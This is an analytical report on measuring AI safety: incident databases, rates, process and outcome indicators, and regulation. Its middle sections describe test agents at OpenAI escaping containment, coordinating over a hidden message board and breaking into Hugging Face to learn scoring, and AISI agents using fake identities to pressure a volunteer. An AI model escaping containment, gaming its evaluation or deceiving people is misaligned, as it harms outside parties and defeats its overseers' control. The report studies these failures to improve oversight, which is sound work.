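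The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms that AI systems have caused in the real world. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before giving it a number. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, so it usually misses events that no journalist covers.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) automatically scans the news, groups articles about the same event, and uses AI to label each event as an incident or a hazard. By mid-September 2026 it had found about 17,000 events, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But eight of its 16 newest entries were hazards, and four of those eight were only warnings or opinions, such as a bank chief's remarks about possible job cuts. The software also groups some articles incorrectly. Two entries appear to describe the same Anthropic report on misuse,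 and another combines a hacking incident with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

Developers also publish reports on people who misused their models. A company looks for misuse on its own service, investigates what it finds and decides which cases to publish. Outsiders can't see the cases it missed or left out.

California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These rules could eventually produce the most comparable figures, because every company must apply the same definition. But both laws concentrate on severe outcomes such as death, so a near miss may not qualify. The reports also go to officials rather than the public.

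### Yearly counts

The AI Incident Database has the longest public series. The yearly figures below come from Stanford University's annual AI Index report, as cited by RockCyber. 2026 has no full-year figure yet, so the last row gives the number of entries that editors added over 12 months.

| Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 149 | Incidents in that year |
| 2024 | 233 | Incidents in that year |
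| 2025 | 362 | Incidents in that year |
| Aug 2025 – July 2026 | 466 | Entries added, whatever the date of the incident |

The count rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Additions also sped up in 2026. Editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July.

The last jump is weak evidence of how many incidents occurred in the summer of 2026. Only 41 of the first 122 entries in that batch have dates between May and July, and 47 have dates before 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that one cluster came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo. The search began with reports of fake election videos and then worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

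Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years also change when incidents are added late. The most recent year is therefore usually the least complete, which makes growth look slower than it was.

The mix of incidents matters even more for detecting a race to the bottom. MIT's analysis of the database found that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. Fraud and other targeted manipulation grew as a share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. In the batch from summer 2026, scams and impersonation were the largest group, with 27 entries, compared with 11 for AI agents and cybersecurity combined. Criminals can often clone a voice without a frontier model, so a rise in fake kidnapping calls is very weak evidence that developers such as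 OpenAI or Google have lowered their standards.

The entries also vary widely in severity. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor counted as one incident a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI to disguise voices and took more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 victims. It also counted as one incident a Spanish website that sold handbags using videos of a craftsman who did not exist.

### From counts to rates

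Suppose recorders find 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second, while use of AI grows from 10 million tasks to 40 million. Recorded incidents have doubled, but the recorded rate has halved, from 10 per million tasks to 5.

That comparison assumes recorders find the same share of incidents in both years. The table below starts from a detection rate of 20% and shows what the same records would mean if detection stayed the same, improved or got worse.

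| | Year 1 | Year 2, same detection | Year 2, better detection | Year 2, worse detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of incidents detected | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |

If detection doubled, the actual number of incidents did not rise and the rate fell by three-quarters. If detection halved, perhaps because journalists lost interest in routine scams, the rate did not change. The database would show the same number of incidents for the second year in all three cases.

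The OECD compares AI incidents with the amount of AI news, which it can count. It notes that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But this share would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI investment, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm per use.

### What exposure data would have to show

Incident records are better for driverless cars, because companies can count miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the figures are still easy to misread. California used to require companies testing driverless cars to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. People used these reports to rank the companies, although the companies tested on different routes and the state had not designed the reports for that purpose. In the federal crash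 data, several reports can describe one crash, some companies learn about crashes more easily than others, and the counts are not adjusted for miles driven.

Lin and colleagues identify four ways such data can fail to match a claim about safety: the event counted may not represent safety, the amount of use may be unknown, the conditions may differ from those the claim covers, or the companies may record events differently. All four problems affect AI incident counts.

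The most useful figures often come from the company under examination. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with a benchmark for human drivers. Public crash databases lack the mileage needed for that comparison. Lin and colleagues would still consider evidence from operators, but want them to disclose their methods so that others can repeat the work where possible.

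AI developers publish overall user numbers and some information about what people use their models for. Occasionally they publish a rate, such as Anthropic's figure for how often its models work around safety filters in internal use. But to calculate a rate of harm, an outsider would need a total for the relevant kind of use. For fraud, that might be the number of conversations about writing persuasive messages to strangers. For break-ins by AI agents, it might be the hours agents spend with network access. The outsider would also need to know what share of that use the company monitors and when its monitoring changed.

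Dividing incidents by total usage does not give a useful rate for every kind of harm. If a company's customers triple their use of a chatbot for recipes, the rate of incidents per conversation will fall even though nothing has become safer.

### Misuse attempted, blocked and completed

Misuse reports also mix attempts that failed with attempts that did damage. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that hostile groups had used its models for cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons work, and that it had blocked multiple attempts at misuse. The OECD's monitor counted this as an incident. That same week, the monitor classified a teenager's use of ChatGPT to plan a school attack as a hazard, because police intervened before anyone was hurt.

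Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model each year, and one in ten of those the company fails to stop causes real harm. In the first year the company stops 200 people, and the other 800 cause 80 harmful events. In the second year it stops 500, and the other 500 cause 50. If the company describes everyone it stopped, its second misuse report will be two and a half times as long as its first, even though harm fell by more than a third.

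A company could also shorten its misuse report by looking less carefully. The report's length partly measures how hard the company searched, so it is closer to a process indicator. To make the reports useful as evidence of harm, companies would need to give separate totals for attempts they detected, attempts they stopped in time, and cases where damage had already occurred. They would also need to say when they started using a new detection method.

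### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of 2026 began during a test at OpenAI and involved no criminals. In July, the company was testing several models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

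According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help. OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the source. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. They were probably 1% to 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

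METR and OpenAI describe the motive slightly differently. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a primary cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored and were less interested in stealing answers. Both organisations partly blame impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

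METR's investigation was detailed but narrow. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in the future.

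California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

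Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). No court has tested that claim yet, but OpenAI's own records contain several warnings.

### Which indicators gave warning?

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
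| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |

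Public process indicators would not have revealed the danger. OpenAI had a safety framework, published system cards and gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. But an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, and system cards and outside pre-release tests seldom cover such models. The incident also began in a dangerous-capability test. Running more of these tests would improve a company's score on process indicators, but it would also give its agents more chances to escape.

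Jailbreak tests would not have helped either, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had also turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran its production review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, the standard ChatGPT setup made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These results suggest the public product was much safer than the test environment, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for.

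Tests of misconduct came closer to predicting the incident. METR and AISI found that OpenAI's models cheated, which indicated the kind of behaviour involved, but their tests could not show that OpenAI's containment would fail.

The clearest warnings were outcomes inside the company. In the events of May and June, controls failed in real use before anyone outside suffered serious harm. OpenAI's training records contained another warning. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

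OpenAI had useful outcome data, but its process for acting on them failed. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. HSE's method of pairing indicators would have suited this control well. One indicator could have counted unauthorised connections, and the other could have measured how often staff stopped a test after an alert.

Detection has since become faster, but stopping a run still takes time. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026).

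### The AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI, a public body dedicated to AI safety, found a similar problem in its own tests less than three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

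This is one of the few incident records with a denominator, so it gives a rate, which is 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%). These rates are rough because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. They also apply only to a difficult exercise with the developers' filters off, and some of the prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond its task.

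AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, which was common practice in such tests, so the agents did not escape. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

The AISI incident suggests that containment can fail without a competitive race. AISI sells no products and has no competitors to beat to market, yet it fell behind the models' abilities much as OpenAI did. Developers' release schedules do, however, put AISI under time pressure. Commercial pressure might have influenced OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, but the company's published account does not show that.

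The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI also quarantined the systems involved. On 1 October, AISI described security changes to its tests and the work that remained. Someone counting days of testing during this period could have mistaken the precautionary stop for a fall in safety effort.

### What one severe event can show

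A severe event can prove that something is possible. The July 2026 incident shows that large groups of AI agents can attack an outside company on their own initiative, which a developer could previously have disputed. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and the first known case of its kind. The incident also shows that specific controls failed on specific dates, which is enough to justify repairing them.

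The event is much weaker evidence about whether standards have fallen. Suppose an event like this has a 10% chance of happening in a year if neither safety standards nor models' abilities change, and a 30% chance if either standards fall or models become better at hacking while standards stay the same. When the event happens, falling standards and better hacking each become three times as likely relative to no change, but their odds relative to each other stay the same. To choose between them, an investigator needs evidence about the company's conduct, such as whether it would have stopped the test after a similar alert two years earlier.

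Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Some of this apparent cluster reflects better detection, because the attack gave companies a reason to search their records, and AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. The cluster is therefore weaker evidence of a trend than several events close together would normally be.

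*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the figure "80 known incidents" to Bonta. Such a total could be useful if it came with a definition of an incident, the dates, and the number of runs investigators examined. METR wants AI companies to log misconduct systematically and investigate the worst cases, preferably with independent researchers. If companies agree, the number of recorded incidents will probably jump in the first year, even if their agents are behaving better.

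## What to conclude when process and outcome disagree

A developer's process indicators can rise or fall while its outcomes get better or worse, which gives four combinations.

| | Outcomes improve | Outcomes worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Process indicators rise | Standards have probably risen | Divergence: empty paperwork, better detection, wider use or more dangerous systems |
| Process indicators fall | Divergence: more productive work, gaming, greater capability or luck | Standards have probably fallen |

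Process and outcome indicators are easier to interpret when they agree. If a developer cuts its testing and its next model is easier to jailbreak, its standards have very probably fallen, but the cause could be competition, a shortage of money or bad management. If both indicators improve, standards have probably risen, as long as different people measured each one. A company that writes its own system card and runs its own tests could make both appear to improve without raising its standards.

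Process and outcome indicators sometimes only appear to disagree, because they concern different hazards, as BP's injury rate and its overdue pipe inspections did, or different periods. A model released in June reflects months of earlier work, and a lawsuit may be about a product from years ago, so the fair comparison is between process figures and later outcomes.

### Less effort, better results

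Each explanation for this divergence predicts something that an outsider, or an inspector with access to the company, could check.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety work has become more productive | Testers using the new, quicker methods find as many planted flaws as testers using the old ones |
| The developer is gaming the measure | The improvement shrinks on attacks or requests the developer has never seen |
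| The model is simply more capable | Equally capable models from developers that did less safety work have improved as much |
| The developer has been lucky | Controls keep failing without causing harm |

Gaming is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a model's failure rate on a well-known set of attacks falls from 10% to 2%, while its failure rate on a new, private set falls from 10% to 8%. The two sets were equally hard for the old model, so about three-quarters of the improvement on the known set is specific to those attacks. The published figure therefore exaggerates how much safer the model has become, although this doesn't prove bad faith, because blocking known attacks is useful.

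Luck matters much more for realised harm than for tests, and near misses are the best evidence of it.

More than one explanation can be true. A developer might adopt better tools that justify somewhat shorter testing, then shorten it further to release sooner.

### More effort, worse results

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The new process is only paperwork | The company postpones no more releases, stops no more tests and fixes no more faults than before |
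| Detection has improved | The new monitoring, run on old records, finds that failures were just as common then |
| More people use the system | Harm per relevant use has stayed the same |
| The systems are more dangerous | Safeguards fail no more often, but each failure does more damage |

Re-examining old records takes little work if the company kept them. If a new monitor finds 50 unauthorised actions a month, and also finds 50 a month in last year's logs, then the apparent increase came entirely from better detection.

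Worse outcomes can also lead to more process, because companies add staff and audits after something goes wrong. For example, companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A chart of that summer would show commitments and serious incidents rising together, but the commitments did not cause the incidents. Comparing dates usually settles the direction of causation, since the new process appears after the harm.

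### Nine companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index can be used to compare companies. Its risk assessment grade covers the tests a company carries out or commissions, and its safety frameworks grade covers written policy. Its current harms grade is meant to cover "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes".

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
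|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The nine companies' rankings on current harms have a correlation of 0.64 with their rankings on risk assessment and 0.74 with their rankings on safety frameworks. With nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.7 one time in 20, so these results are modest evidence that companies with better processes have better outcomes.

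Nearly all of the correlation between process and outcomes comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six. Among those six, the correlations are −0.35 and 0.06. The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have more money and more safety researchers than most of their rivals, which could improve their processes and their outcomes separately. The two process grades have a correlation of 0.95, so they are nearly a single measurement.

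The harms grade is not a pure outcome measure either. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and the others include company practices such as watermarking, privacy settings and the policy on military use. The same panel also graded every domain, so an expert who thinks well of a company may give it higher grades in all of them.

Comparing the risk assessment grades with raw benchmark scores avoids that problem. Meta's model has no scores, which leaves eight companies.

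| Measure of outcomes | Rank correlation with risk assessment grade |
|---|---|
| The panel's current harms grade | 0.70 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (such as lying under pressure) | 0.63 |
| HELM Safety | 0.47 |
| TrustLLM (truthfulness, privacy and four other qualities) | 0.26 |
| AIR-Bench (refusing requests that break laws or company policies) | 0.05 |

The panel's harms grade agrees with its risk assessment grade more closely than any benchmark does. Favouritism could explain that, but so could the panel's attention to real incidents, which benchmarks miss. The benchmark figures are also sensitive to individual scores. The HELM Safety average for Google's model leaves out a zero on a test of social bias, which the model may have received only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Including the zero would lower the HELM Safety correlation from 0.47 to 0.21.

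#### Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai

Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, got an F for risk assessment but did better on current harms than Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight, and Z.ai's had the highest AIR-Bench score.

Missing evidence may be part of the explanation. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the institute's survey, so it may run tests that nobody outside the company knows about. Z.ai said in its response that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

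Z.ai's AIR-Bench result may also overstate its model's safety, because AIR-Bench rewards refusals. On XSTest, which checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness, Z.ai's model scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight. A model that refuses too many harmless requests would score well on AIR-Bench and poorly on XSTest.

Chinese law is another possible explanation, because it requires AI companies to label generated content and protect users' data, both of which count towards the harms grade. But DeepSeek is subject to the same law and got a D−.

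The best-fitting explanation is that the benchmarks mostly measure everyday refusals. A company can train a model to refuse without running the expensive tests for dangerous capabilities that earn a good risk assessment grade. That grade was also a poor guide to how models handled expert virology questions they ought to refuse. On a scale where 100 is worst, Alibaba Cloud's model scored 99.5, so it apparently answered almost all of them. However, Google's model had the same score, OpenAI's scored 84, and xAI's scored 44, even though xAI got a D− for risk assessment.

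#### Meta and xAI

Meta has the opposite pattern, with a C− for its safety framework and a D− for harms. Without benchmark scores, reviewers had to base the harms grade on other evidence. One cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. Meta's fuller framework is recent, and harms that led to a jury finding by mid-2026 must have happened earlier, so delay is enough to explain the gap between the grades. If the framework works, models that Meta releases under it should have fewer serious incidents per user.

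xAI ranked above Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai on both process grades but got an F for harms, mainly over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. Since xAI has no known procedure linking its danger thresholds to releases, paperwork without effect is a plausible reading.

### OpenAI from 2025 to 2026

Process and outcome seem to have disagreed in both directions at OpenAI. Insiders said in April 2025 that the company had cut its testing time sharply, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

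More productive safety work explains the jailbreak results well. OpenAI added layered defences after its testing time had shrunk. From April to June 2026, it also offered outsiders $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every one of five biology questions.

Gaming is a weaker explanation. FAR.AI drew most of its attacks at random, so OpenAI could not have prepared for those specific attacks, although it could have studied the public techniques behind them. Greater capability explains even less, because Google's and xAI's flagship models are also highly capable and were much easier to jailbreak.

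Nothing in the published accounts connects the break-in to OpenAI's earlier cuts to its testing. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research prototype, so more time to examine o3 before its release in 2025 would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's public process indicators looked good just before the break-in. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and varied outside evaluators. The break-in is therefore better understood as a case where process indicators rose while outcomes worsened. Better detection does not explain this, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood it. More dangerous systems and wider use could both explain it, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that were capable enough to find a way out. Safety processes that had no effect could also explain it, because a monitoring tool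 raised an alert in June and staff let the test continue.

Matching each process indicator to its own hazard removes most of the contradiction.

| Hazard | OpenAI's process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals jailbreak a public model | Layered defences from July 2025, bounties | No universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests |
| A released model has a dangerous ability nobody noticed | Testing time cut by April 2025; METR later had two to three weeks | No public measure |
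| Agents escape from the company's own tests | Alerts raised, but staff did not connect them | Break-in at Hugging Face |

The cut in testing time belongs in the second row, which has no outcome data. Neither the good jailbreak results nor the break-in can show whether the cut was dangerous.

One process indicator was closely related to the failure, namely that some outside testing finished only after broad internal use. Using evidence it had collected by 3 June, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. Meta reported that it had done so for its Muse Spark model. Following the advice might not have stopped the attack, because it concerned employees using new models rather than containment during tests, but it did address the part of the company where the failure occurred.

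OpenAI could show whether competition played a part by publishing how many staff hours and how much computing power it spent on jailbreak defences and on containment each year. If effort moved from containment to jailbreak defences, that would support the theory that competition favours the kinds of safety customers can see.

### When falling effort should trigger an inspection

A regulator often has to act before anyone knows which explanation is right. Suppose one developer in 20 has a hidden weakness in how it contains its agents. The weakness raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.1% to 1%, which adds $90 million a year to expected losses. An inspection costs $5 million and detects the weakness in 70% of the developers that have it, who then repair it. It also wrongly faults 10% of sound developers, causing delays that cost each of them $20 million.

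If p is the probability that a developer has the weakness, the net benefit of inspecting it, in millions of dollars, is

0.7 × 90 × p − 5 − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is above about 11%. Inspecting every developer would therefore lose money, since only 5% have the weakness.

Now suppose that developers with the weakness are four times as likely as sound ones to have halved their testing time, because hurry causes both. For a developer that has halved it, p rises to 17%. Its model then does well in jailbreak tests. These tests don't examine containment, so 60% of developers with the weakness would do as well, compared with 80% of sound ones. The good result therefore lowers p only to 14%, and the regulator should still inspect.

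| What the regulator knows | Chance of the weakness | Net benefit of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5% | −$3.8 million |
| Testing time has halved | 17% | +$4.3 million |
| Testing time has halved, good jailbreak results | 14% | +$1.9 million |
| Testing time has halved, good results in a test of containment | 5% | −$3.8 million |

The last row keeps the pass rate for sound developers at 80% but assumes that only 20% of weak ones would pass. A good result on such a test cancels the warning from the shorter testing time. The weight of a good result therefore depends on whether the test would detect the hazard that the regulator is worried about, and a falling attack success rate is no reason to ignore a warning about a different hazard.

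These figures are all invented, and changing them can change the answer. If the accident would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, an inspection is worthwhile only when the regulator is at least about 84% sure of the weakness. Inspecting when effort falls is sensible if the worst outcome would be very costly, but wasteful if the possible harms are minor.

Developers would also react to the trigger, and some might leave a model with testers for longer without giving them more to do. A regulator would need to inspect a few other developers at random, both to deter this and to find out how often shorter testing coincides with a weakness. Nobody currently knows whether that ratio is four or one.

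### Rules about process and rules about results

Regulators who write general rules must decide whether to require certain work or a certain result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule. A technology rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance rule sets a result and lets the company decide how to reach it. A management rule requires the company to study its own risks and write a plan to control them, and often to carry out that plan.

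They argue that performance rules work where a regulator can easily measure the result or something closely correlated with it. Technology rules work where companies are alike and their methods change slowly. Management rules make most sense where neither condition holds. In AI, methods change too fast for most technology rules. Jailbreak resistance is easy to measure, so a performance rule is possible, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one attempt at one. Nobody can measure the chance that agents will escape from a company's tests, so that hazard needs a management rule.

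The White House deadlines announced in December 2026 are voluntary and are mainly management rules. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should prevent models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fairly describes what went wrong in July.

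#### The case for process rules

A process rule can take effect before a disaster, and it can apply to things outsiders never get to test, such as research prototypes. It also uses the company's own knowledge, since engineers who build a test environment know its weak points better than any official. A duty to analyse hazards makes managers look for problems they might prefer not to find.

American food regulation offers some evidence that this can work even when compliance is poor. From the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, usually an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* had become about 10% to 60% less common than before the rule, depending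 on the product.

This divergence between process and outcome also has several possible explanations. Incomplete plans may still have made plants cleaner. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. The department had also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, and these performance rules may have caused some of the improvement. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not account for other causes. In Massachusetts, industry's use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% during the 1990s under a planning law, but neighbouring states without a comparable law also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

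The main danger is that companies do the paperwork and little else. Food inspectors visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read the records. Companies also have little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector would never notice. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

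Outside auditors reduce this danger only if they are independent. Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom companies choose and pay to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. AI developers already have similar relationships with evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

#### The case for a performance floor

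A performance floor sets a minimum result that every company must reach. Companies can use the cheapest method that reaches it, but good documentation cannot make up for a bad result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that under such rules the regulator has to judge only whether the company achieved the outcome. A floor also applies to the weakest developer, which matters most when an attacker can choose between models. If better tools have made a shorter testing period sufficient, the developer can show this by meeting the floor.

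But a floor covers only what someone can measure. The same paper notes that most human activities have no generally agreed measure of performance, and suggests requiring an AI system to do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. That helps with reading medical scans but not with a task no person does, such as running thousands of hacking agents at once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators should not rely on benchmark scores at all and should instead require human involvement in high-risk uses.

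Test results can also come too late. The Department of Agriculture did not think bacterial limits were enough on their own, because laboratories can test only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results come back. AI models likewise reach employees, and sometimes customers, before testers have finished.

#### Combining the two

The strongest arguments on each side concern different hazards, so regulators can use a different kind of rule for each. A floor on test results suits jailbreaks on dangerous subjects, where tests are cheap to run, several developers already do well, and regulators can replace old attacks with new ones. Containment needs a process rule, along with a count of failed controls to check whether the process works. The food regulators combined process and outcome rules in much the same way. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends a similar compromise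 for Britain. Frontier developers would have broad duties but could choose how to meet them, and a regulator could change the rules as the technology changes.

A process rule for containment also has to cover whether the plan is carried out. Coglianese and Lazer show that a duty to plan is enough only when carrying out the plan is in the company's own interest. Containment takes up the developer's time, while part of the damage from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, so someone has to check that the controls operate and staff act on alerts.

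If the six companies keep their promises, the number with an outside auditor will look impressive in January 2027, whatever the auditors have found. It would be more useful to know how many controls the auditors tested in operation, how many of those failed, and what each company changed as a result.
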